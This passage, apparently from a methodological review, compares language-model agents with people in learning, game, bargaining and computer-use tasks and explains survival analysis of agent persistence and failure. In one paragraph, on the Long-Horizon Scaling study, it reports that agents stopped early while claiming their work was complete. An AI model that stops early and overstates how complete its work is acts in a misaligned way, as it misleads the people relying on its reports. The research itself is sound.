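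To study the rules behind these averages, Horowitz and Plonsky compared each choice with that of an imaginary player who always takes whichever option paid more last time. In Task 1, Gemini with the full list agreed with this player 81% of the time, and people agreed 67% of the time. Combined with the averages, these figures imply that, if the loss came up on one trial in ten, Gemini chose B about 80% of the time after a gain and only about 15% after a loss. People followed the last result much less. Someone who chose B on a random 71% of trials would also agree with the imaginary player 67% of the time.

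Rare, surprising results made people more likely to switch options, even to the one that had just done badly. Neither model did this. When B had just lost 10 points, people who had chosen it left it 33% of the time, compared with 22% after a gain. People who had chosen A, and so had avoided the loss, moved to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% when B had gained.

People also reacted with a delay. They chose the risky option in Task 1 most often three trials after its big loss, then gradually less often, as though they thought another loss was due. The models avoided it on the very next trial and had mostly returned to it one trial later. A transition table with rows for the last choice and the last result would show the effect of surprise but not this delayed pattern. Horowitz and Plonsky found the pattern by plotting the choice rate at each number of trials after a rare event, which takes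 far less data than a high-order table.

### Newer models and other learning tasks

Newer models don't show the same pattern in every learning task. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on reversal learning, where the better of two options changes during the task, with human data as a reference. The models almost always repeated their choice after a win and tended only weakly to switch after a loss, whereas the 2024 models had dropped the risky option after a single large loss. Staying after a loss is often sensible in reversal learning because even the better option sometimes fails. We therefore need to know how often people stay to judge whether a model stays too often.

 

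Models can also respond more weakly than people do to recent results when forecasting. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people and models forecast the next day's demand from past figures. On a measure of how closely forecasts follow recent changes, people scored 0.59 when demand was stable and 0.89 when it was unstable, and every model scored lower. The models reproduced the direction of known human biases in such experiments, but not their size. An agent's dependence on recent results therefore varies with the model and the task.

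### Programs that describe how a player chooses

Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people react in waves because they look for patterns in the results, and they predict that people, but not language models, would find real patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this prediction for newer models. The researchers used existing data from 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents, or bots. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and countered them. The researchers then had four language models play each bot 20 times.

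Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed-pattern bots. These models found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on.

Win rates don't show how a player chooses, so the researchers searched for short programs that predict each player's moves. A program receives both players' last moves and the reward, updates its memory and gives a probability for each next move. The search works as follows:

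1. A language model proposes changes to an existing program.
2. An algorithm fits the program's adjustable numbers to the recorded games.
3. The program earns a score for predicting games that the fitting did not use, and another for simplicity.
4. The best programs become the starting points for further changes.

The researchers chose the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. A program that gives each move a probability of one third would score 0.333.

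The programs for people and for the three stronger models all learn which moves have worked well after each combination of last moves. They also predict the opponent's next move, but from different records. The human program counts how often the opponent plays each move. The Gemini programs keep a transition table of the opponent's next move given its previous one, and GPT 5.1's program keeps a larger table. Suppose a bot usually plays paper after rock, scissors after paper and rock after scissors. It plays each move equally often, so the counts don't help, but the transition table soon reveals the cycle. The human program can still learn to beat this bot from its record of which moves worked well.

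To check whether these differences matter, the researchers refitted each program to every other player's games. The Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs were almost interchangeable, and swapping them lowered the score by at most 0.017. The human program predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and it was better than those programs at predicting people's moves.

These scores come from teacher-forced tests, so a program that predicts well might still play differently when it runs freely. The researchers present the programs as hypotheses, not as accounts of what happens inside a person or a model. The human program describes an average of 411 people, some of whom may well have tracked the opponent's sequences.

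### Comparing the parameters of a fitted model

Researchers more often start with a single cognitive model, fit it to each player and compare the resulting parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for the Iowa Gambling Task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. Players drew 80 cards from four decks. Decks A and B paid more per card but carried heavy penalties, so C and D were better in the long run. All five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose C and D more often than the 120 human participants did.

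The cognitive model in this study has four parameters. In its usual form, it first turns a card's result *x* into a subjective value:

$$u(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda |x|^{\alpha} & x<0\end{cases}$$

Here α is sensitivity to the size of the result and λ is loss aversion. If λ is 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. After each card, the model multiplies its estimates for all four decks by *A* and adds *u*(*x*) to the estimate for the chosen deck. A result from *k* cards ago therefore has weight *A*^*k*. After ten cards, the weight is 0.35 if *A* is 0.9 and 0.001 if *A* is 0.5. The fourth parameter, *c*, sets how consistently the player picks the deck with the highest estimate.

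All five language models had higher values than people for *A*, α and *c*, and all except GPT-4o had higher loss aversion. Taken literally, these values mean that the models remembered earlier outcomes for longer and chose more consistently. By contrast, Horowitz and Plonsky found strong reliance on the last outcome, but the studies used different models and prompts, and the gambling task shows only the outcome of the chosen deck.

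Comparing parameters in this way works only if the cognitive model fits both people and agents. Suppose a player alternates between two options regardless of the rewards. A model that chooses by learned value can't represent alternation, so its best fit sets consistency near zero and gives each option a probability of about one half. The player would appear to choose at random, although every choice is predictable. Li and colleagues report that their estimates converged, which means the fitting procedure settled on an answer, but the model could still describe one of the groups badly.

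*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, and got some strange values for loss aversion: 1,000 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 0.57 for Gemini-Pro and 66 for people. Earlier estimates for people are typically around 2. The value of 1,000 is probably the limit of the search rather than a measurement. The theory also fits GPT-5.1's choices better than people's, with correlations between predictions and choices of 1.00 and 0.67 respectively.

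A researcher can check the fit by measuring how well the cognitive model predicts new choices in each group, and by simulating choices with the fitted model to see whether they match each group's behaviour. Some differences are visible without a cognitive model. In the last ten rounds of the gambling task, people chose the two good decks about equally often, while each language model preferred one of them. In a card-sorting task from the same study, the language models other than DeepSeek-R1 made most of their errors by keeping to an old rule after it had changed, while people made mostly other kinds of errors.

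### Cooperation on a network

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) compares people and models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player earns at least as much by defecting as by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In an earlier experiment with people, each player made one choice per round that applied to all of their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 each, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and everyone else earned nothing. The experiment used two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Each network also had a version in which players' neighbours changed every round.

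The researchers tried nine open models on the lattice and continued with Llama 4, whose cooperation rate was closest to people's. In both the human and Llama 4 groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. With fixed neighbours, the correlation between the human and model cooperation curves was about 0.6 on both networks, and the typical gap was about 10 percentage points. Some of this agreement comes from picking the closest of nine models.

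The agreement was weaker for individuals. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated and the standard deviation of that share across players.

| | People: average | Llama 4: average | People: spread | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
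| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The agents varied much less than people, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours. There, the Wasserstein distance between people's and agents' cooperation shares was 0.091, equal to the difference between their averages. The agents may have varied more on this network because they had different numbers of neighbours and so faced different situations.

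As a baseline, the researchers simulated identical players who cooperated at random at the average human rate. These players were closer to people than the Llama agents were on the lattice with changing neighbours (0.125 against 0.136) and on the uneven network with fixed neighbours (0.074 against 0.091). Using the human average gave the random players an advantage, but they followed no strategy.

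The agents differed most from people in the rules they followed. Under *conditional cooperation*, a player's chance of cooperating depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the previous round. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the agents' chance of cooperating after they had just cooperated typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After they had defected, the gap was about 24 points, and the agents responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite way from people.

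Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 40-point gap to about 26. This may be weak evidence about Llama's rule, because random players cooperate half the time whatever their neighbours do, and mixing them in changes the pooled result. The prompts also described only the previous round, while people could remember earlier ones, so the study didn't test whether the model would use a longer history.

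### Asking for the response to each situation

In the network game, a researcher can estimate a rule only from situations that come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead described every possible situation to each model and asked for its choice, 50 times per situation. If a player's choice depends only on the last round, a strategy in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

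| Chance of cooperating | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| After both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After only the other player defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After only the model defected | 100% | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| After both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 56% |

When the models played one another for at least ten rounds, they cooperated in every round of every game, so their averages were identical. Their strategies still differed, which would show if one player defected by accident. Given the probabilities in the table, two copies of Llama would take about four rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation, and two copies of Gemini about ten. Two copies of GPT-4o would defect from then on. Two copies of Claude would take turns defecting, because each cooperates after exploiting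 the other and defects after being exploited. These calculations treat 0 out of 50 as a probability of zero, but the true probability could be as high as about 6%.

The method is limited because the prompt determines how much history the model can use. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, Claude sometimes defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Small changes in wording also affect the models' choices. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always.

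No people took part in this study, so it can compare models with people only in general terms. In earlier experiments, people cooperated less when a game was more likely to end after each round. Gemini and GPT-5 did the same, but Claude and Llama cooperated just as much as before. Asking people about the same five situations would allow a direct comparison.

### Agreement on averages and outcomes

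Some studies report much closer agreement between models and people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with more than 500 people on 121 games with different payoffs. Across the games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.78 for game theory's predictions for fully rational players. This result is useful to researchers who want to know which payoffs encourage cooperation.

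The correlation concerns the average choice of a population in a single encounter. Each game lasted one round, so there were no earlier rounds that could affect players' choices. Llama also cooperated less than people overall (40% against 48%), a difference that a correlation doesn't measure. An earlier study sorted these participants into five groups, such as people who always cooperate and people who try to stay ahead of the other player, but an average can't show whether Llama's choices contained the same mixture.

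The agreement also depended on the method. When the researchers asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. Its choices followed the human pattern after they revised the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with faulty logic. The result does not extend to all models. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation, finds that recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas.

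*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar outcomes in a longer task. The researchers put 216 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips over nine turns. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups made up entirely of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the maximum possible gain and human groups achieved 59%.

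People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed trades that would leave them worse off more often than people did. GPT-4o agents also committed chips early that they could have traded on better terms later.

The group's total gain doesn't show this generosity. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Each blue chip the first player gives the second adds $0.70 to the total, whatever the second player gives in return. If the first player trades five blue chips for one green chip, the group gains $3.50, but the first player loses $0.50 and the second gains $4.00. In a group of identical agents, both the loss and the gain go to copies of the same agent. If the second player were a person, that person would gain the $4.00,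 and the group's total would be the same.

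## Survival analysis: when people and agents stop, switch or fail

Two groups of players can cooperate equally often over a whole game and still differ in when cooperation breaks down. *Survival analysis* studies how long it takes for an *event* to happen. In medicine, the event is often a death. In a comparison of people and agents, it might be a player's first defection, a shopper's decision to leave or an agent's first error. Unlike a plain average of times, the method can also use runs in which the event never happened.

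### A survival curve from five runs

Suppose five people look for a hotel on a booking site, and the event is giving up. One gives up at step 2, one at step 5 and one at step 7. Another person's recording breaks off after step 3, and the last person is still searching when the session ends after step 10. The last two runs are *censored*, which means we know the two people hadn't given up by steps 3 and 10, but not when they would have.

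Leaving out the censored runs, or treating them as if the people gave up when the recording stopped, tends to make people look less persistent than they are. The *Kaplan–Meier curve* instead counts each person for as long as we observe them. At every step where someone gives up, we multiply the curve by the share of people still under observation who carried on.

| Step | Under observation | Give up | Share who carry on | Curve |
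|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.27 |

An estimated 27% of people continue past step 7, but the estimate is rough because it comes from only five runs. Its 95% confidence interval is 0% to 71%, calculated with Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) also applies to its agents.

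The curve is also misleading if censoring is related to the event. For example, a harness might stop any agent that repeats the same action ten times. If we treat those runs as censored, we assume that the agents would have given up at the same rate as the others, which is doubtful for agents that were stuck.

The time axis must also mean the same thing for people and agents. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compares people, computer-use agents and text-only models in a card game where players decide when to act. The computer-use agents could match people's success rates but took much longer to finish. The text-only models had no real clock, because the researchers prompted them at simulated time steps. Plotting survival curves for all three groups in seconds would therefore mix real and simulated time.

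### Comparing hazards

The *hazard* at a step is the probability that the event happens there, given that it hasn't happened before. For the hotel searchers, the estimated hazard is 1/5 at step 2 and 1/3 at step 5. To compare people's hazards with an agent's, a researcher can turn each run into one row of data per step, up to the event or the point of censoring, and fit a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+\beta A_i+\gamma A_i(t-1)$$

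Here *A* is 1 for an agent and 0 for a person. The α terms let people's hazard take any value at each step. The difference between agents and people at step 1 is β, and it changes by γ with each further step.

Suppose people who have cooperated so far defect with probability 0.10 in every round. If β is −1.10 and γ is 0.55, the agent's odds of a first defection are a third of people's in round 1, equal to theirs in round 3 and three times theirs in round 5. The agent's hazard in those rounds is 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25. Without γ, the model would have a single odds ratio for the whole game, which could hide the difference between the agent and people.

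The *log-rank test*, a standard test for comparing survival curves, has the same weakness. It adds up, over all steps, the difference between the number of agent runs that had the event and the number we would expect if people and agents had equal hazards. Positive and negative differences can cancel, as in this example with 100 people and 100 agent runs:

| | People who quit | Agents that quit | Agents expected to quit |
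|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20 |
| Step 2 | 4 of 70 | 28 of 90 | 18 |

After step 1, 90% of agents and 70% of people are left, but after step 2 the figures are 62% and 66%, so the curves cross. The test still shows no difference, because 38 agents quit in total, exactly the expected number.

The *restricted mean survival time* is the average number of steps until the event, with every run counted only up to a chosen limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. For the hotel searchers, with a limit of 10 steps, it is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.53 + 3 × 0.27, or about 6.3. It is easy to interpret because it is in units of time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, reports that novices with access to a language model succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner than those with only the internet.

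These averages can also mislead when the curves cross. With a limit of three steps, the people in the log-rank example last 2.36 steps on average and the agents last 2.52. With a limit of seven steps, both average exactly 5 if nobody else quits. Researchers should therefore choose the limit before they see the data and show the curves as well.

### Runs that can end in several ways

Someone who has booked a hotel can no longer give up looking for one. If we treat successful runs as censored, the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates how many people would give up if nobody could succeed. Suppose 60 of 100 people succeed at step 1, then 20 succeed and 20 give up at step 2. Only 20% of people gave up, but the curve would show 50%, because half of those still searching at step 2 gave up.

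A *competing-risks* estimate avoids this by tracking all the possible endings together. The *cumulative incidence* of giving up is

$$I_{\text{quit}}(t)=\sum_{s\le t}S(s-1)\,h_{\text{quit}}(s)$$

where *S*(*s* − 1) is the share of runs that have not ended in any way before step *s*. In the example, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

The hazards are worth reporting too. Suppose an agent never succeeds at step 1 but, like people, gives up with probability 0.5 if it reaches step 2. Half of its runs end in giving up, compared with 20% of people's. The agent is no more likely than people to give up at either step, but more of its runs reach step 2.

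Classifying an ending can be difficult. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of runs the agent stopped voluntarily, after a median of 32% of the budget. In 87% of these cases, the agent said in its final message that the work was complete. Yet other runs of the same model on the same task, with similar scores at that point, gained 4.8 points out of 100 on average when they kept going. We could reasonably call such a stop either finishing or giving up, so a comparison between agents and people needs a rule for classifying such stops that applies to both.

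Zheng and colleagues also used a hazard model to find out what preceded a stop. They compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, so the task's difficulty could not explain the result. Agents tended to stop soon after submitting work for grading, even if the submission had not improved their score. The current score did not predict stopping.

### A delayed reward over 20 steps

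In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a text version with eight language models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At each of 20 steps, the model chose whether to wait or eat. Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and waiting through all 20 steps earned two.

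The researchers collected 84,540 runs across 64 versions of the task. The versions varied the age of the character the model played, how much the character liked marshmallows, whether the model saw what others had done, and whether it had to question itself before choosing.

The models ate the marshmallow early in 14,025 runs, or 17%. The hazard was 6.2% at the first step and low afterwards, but its shape varied by model. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat hazards. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hazard was highest at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B's peaked both early and late.

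The hazard model gives these odds ratios for eating at any given step:

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child character, compared with adult | 8.65 |
| Senior character, compared with adult | 5.60 |
| No stated liking for marshmallows, compared with craving them | 0.24 |
| Required to question itself, compared with optional | 1.10 |
| Unable to see others' choices, compared with able | 0.99 |

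Each odds ratio applies to all 20 steps, so it can't show whether playing a child matters more at the start than at the end. Pooling may also account for some of the early peak. If some combinations of model and character nearly always eat at once and others nearly always wait, the pooled hazard will start high and then fall.

The paper reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps, which is hard to interpret. It also reports that 82.45% of runs never ended in eating, and on a 20-step scale these runs alone would contribute 16.49 steps to the mean. Bogdanov and colleagues may have numbered the steps from 0 to 19, which would lower the mean.

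Models told to play a child ate sooner, but the study had no human participants, so it does not show whether they wait as long as children do. The models' stated reasons changed over time, from craving in early steps to fatigue and weighing pros and cons in later ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely learned this pattern from how people write about self-control, and did not actually tire.

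### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates the length of software task that each agent completes half of the time. It defines length as the time a person needs, regardless of how long the agent takes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that about four people typically attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of tasks, an expert sets the length instead. If a person gave up after eight hours, that attempt would not affect the task's length, although a survival analysis would use those eight hours.

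In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, success rates decline exponentially with task length, and doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. One possible reason is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

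This model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

People's success rates fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If the hazard were constant, their success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be only 0.4%, but it was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the constant-hazard prediction as 6.25%, which is the figure for four half-lives.)

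Later fits used a *Weibull curve*, which allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The scale *s* stretches the curve, and the shape *k* determines whether the hazard falls (*k* below 1), stays constant (*k* = 1) or rises (*k* above 1). The estimated shape was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. If people and agents both completed half of all one-hour tasks, these shapes would imply the following success rates:

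| | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.37, as for people | 74% | 50% | 22% |
| *k* = 0.6, as for some agents | 84% | 50% | 9% |
| *k* = 1, constant hazard | 93% | 50% | 0.4% |

METR's curves compare success rates on different tasks and don't follow runs through a task, so they can't establish that people recover from mistakes better than agents as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern as better recovery would.

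Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 at every step and the other half have a hazard of 0.5. If an agent starts 1,000 runs, split equally between easy and hard tasks, the expected numbers are:

| Step | Easy runs left | Hard runs left | Failures | Observed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 + 250 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 450 | 250 | 45 + 125 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 40.5 + 62.5 | 0.19 |

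The observed hazard falls because most runs on hard tasks fail early, leaving mainly runs on easy ones, even though no task gets safer as the agent works on it. Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Ord also pointed out in the essay that the human curve mixes people of different ability, whereas each agent's curve describes a single model. People's lower *k* could therefore simply reflect more mixing.

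Zhao proves that the fitted shape is a lower limit on the shape within tasks. The proof assumes that each task's hidden difficulty multiplies its hazard, and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. With fitted shapes of 0.37 for people and 0.6 for agents, the hazard within tasks could therefore rise for people and fall for agents, or the reverse.

The minutes a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of progress for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks taking people 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside this range. This is another reason not to read the curve as a minute-by-minute record of a run.

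### What repeated runs and step records add

If an agent attempts each task several times, researchers can estimate how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds on 70% of one-step tasks. If the tasks were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 49% of the time (0.7²). Because the tasks differ, both runs succeed 53% of the time, the average of 0.9² and 0.5².

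The agent's success rate on two-step tasks is also 53%. Zhao shows that a constant hazard would produce this match, since two runs of one task would then carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult task twice as long. If two runs both succeeded more often than one run of the longer task, that would suggest that the hazard rises within tasks, and if they did so less often, that it falls.

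METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Using these runs, Zhao found no good evidence that the hazard falls within tasks for any model. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older dataset. They were less clear for the newer dataset, and none of its ten leading models showed a reliable rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

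Reading these results as hazards within a task assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task (the *prefix assumption*). Zhao tested a version of this with chains of arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to 48.

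The assumption also failed for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps. For both models, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Lengthening a task can thus make its opening steps harder, which success rates for whole tasks generally can't show.

Step-level records show where each run first went wrong, so researchers can use them to calculate the hazard within runs and to compare the same steps in short and long versions of a task. In the 48-step chains, the risk of error was higher in the second half than in the first for at least some problems. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain. These tests covered only two models and one kind of arithmetic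 problem. They included no people, so they don't show whether longer tasks affect people in the same way.

### Direct comparisons with people

Researchers have seldom used survival analysis to compare agents with people on the same task. One example is *Reason to Play* (2026), which plots the share of video-game levels solved against steps taken for people, reinforcement-learning agents and eight reasoning models. The event is a player's first win on a level, so the curves show how quickly players succeed, not how readily they give up. The study separately measures the steps needed for each later win, which helps show whether a player is slow to find a solution or slow to carry it out.

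*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on persistence, although it does not use survival analysis. One experiment compared five models with existing data from people in a 300-round fishing game. Players fill a net with crab, octopus or fish, and each round offers different amounts of the three. Filling a net earns a point, but players who switch to another animal lose what is already in the net.

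The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be than staying for a player to be equally likely to do either. An ideal player would score 0, and a positive score means the player stays too long.

| | Average switching threshold | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

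Gemini came close to people on both measures, but the human data were public and may have been in its training data. Qwen's threshold was also similar to people's, but it filled fewer nets, partly because it chose the best alternative less often when it switched. Centaur switched too early.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate a threshold. Survival analysis could include it by treating a player's first switch as the event and censoring the other 30 runs at round 300. An analysis of individual nets could treat filling and abandoning a net as competing events. A hazard model could include the current offers and the amount already in the net, to test whether people and agents respond differently to a better offer as the net fills.

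The Amazon shopping records described earlier would support a similar analysis, because they show whether each session ended in buying or leaving. Complete sessions in which agents shop on their own under the same conditions are missing.

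## How much people differ from one another, and when a gap is real

The distance between an agent's run and a person's is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two people usually are. Even people with similar experience can differ a lot. Among the six experienced programmers in the terminal study by Hu and colleagues, average time per task ranged from 32 to 206 seconds, and the average number of key presses from 35 to 72.

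The *human–human baseline* is the average distance between two different people doing the same task. Researchers often divide the agent's average distance from people by it:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{average distance between the agent and a person}}{\text{average distance between two people}}$$

If the ratio is 2, the agent is twice as far from people as they are from one another.

### COGENT: closer to people, but still far away

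Chi and colleagues used this ratio to test COGENT, a program that simulates a computer user with separate components for what the user notices, remembers, understands, intends and does. A researcher can change one component, for example by deleting a remembered shortcut, and see how the simulated user's behaviour changes.

The comparison included a standard computer-use agent and the same agent prompted to act like a human user. Another version of the prompted agent made five proposals at each step and took the most common one, so that it used about as many model calls as COGENT. These three agents and COGENT all ran on GPT-5.4.

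| | COGENT | Standard | Prompted | Prompted, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human actions predicted | 59.8% | 52.2% | 53.7% | not tested |
| Live tasks: distance between action frequencies | 0.272 | 0.370 | 0.418 | 0.389 |
| Live tasks: distance between sequences | 0.511 | 0.595 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Live tasks: ratio to human–human distance | 2.02 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 1.89 |

COGENT predicted people's next actions better than the prompted agent did, by 6 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 9). In the 43 live tasks, its sequences were also closer to people's by normalised edit distance. But after each agent's distance from people was divided by the variation among people, the two ratios differed by only 0.13 in COGENT's favour, with an interval from 0.43 in its favour to 0.17 against it. The data therefore don't show which agent is closer to people on this measure.

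The two measures can disagree because Chi and colleagues calculated a ratio for each task and then averaged the ratios. Suppose that on one task people are 0.50 apart and the agent is 0.60 from them. On another, people are 0.10 apart and the agent is 0.30 from them. The ratios are 1.2 and 3, which average 2.1. Dividing the agent's average distance from people by the average distance between people gives 0.45/0.30, or 1.5. In the live tasks, people were 0.344 apart on average, so dividing the averages gives about 1.5 for COGENT and 1.8 for the prompted agent.

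Averaging the ratios gives more weight to tasks that people do in much the same way, where an unusual run is more informative. But the average becomes unstable when people hardly differ. To avoid dividing by zero, Chi and colleagues add 0.000001 to each baseline. On a task where all the people did exactly the same thing, an agent at a distance of 0.1 would have a ratio of 100,000. The averages here are near 2, so no such extreme ratio affected them.

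Some of the distance comes from how actions are represented. The human data contain no double clicks or right clicks, but the agents' action lists allow both, so any such step by an agent counts as different from everything people did. This makes the ratio larger, because the human–human baseline has no such mismatch.

COGENT's sequences may also be closer to people's more because of extra computation than because of its design, since they were not reliably closer than those of the prompted agent with voting. Its mix of actions was closer to people's, though. In a separate prediction test, clearing COGENT's working memory between steps made no detectable difference. Stopping it from assessing the result of its previous action lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, and nearly half of the correct predictions it lost were about people's decisions to stop. The mix of predicted actions stayed almost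 the same, so comparing action frequencies alone would not have revealed the change.

### Why a ratio near one doesn't prove a match

The gap was much smaller in the terminal study by Hu and colleagues. Subtracting its similarity scores from 100 turns them into distances. The ratio of the person-to-agent distance to the person-to-person distance is then about 0.92 for raw keys (from scores of 34.1 and 28.6) and 1.07 for classes of keys (from 60.1 and 62.7). Neither difference was statistically reliable.

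These ratios are not directly comparable with COGENT's. A normalised distance can't exceed 1, so the ratio of two average distances can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline. In the terminal study, people's raw key sequences were 0.71 apart on average, so even an agent that had nothing in common with them would have a ratio of only 1.4. COGENT's baseline of 0.344 allows a ratio of up to 2.9.

A ratio near one also doesn't show whether the agent varies as people do. The agent that always took 8 steps, while people took 4 or 12, has a ratio of exactly 1. In the terminal study, two runs of the agent on the same task had similarity scores between 73.9 and 85.7, depending on the measure, so the agent was much more consistent than the group of people.

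Energy distance compares the agent–human distance with the human–human and agent–agent distances. If the agent's runs had the same distribution as people's, twice the agent–human distance would equal the sum of the other two. For classes of keys, twice the agent–human distance is about 80, while the other two add up to between 52 and 64. This is a rough check because the published figures are medians, but it suggests a real difference in variety. Letters and symbols also made up more of the agent's input (73.6%) than of people's (42.6%), while people used navigation keys three times as often as the agent did.

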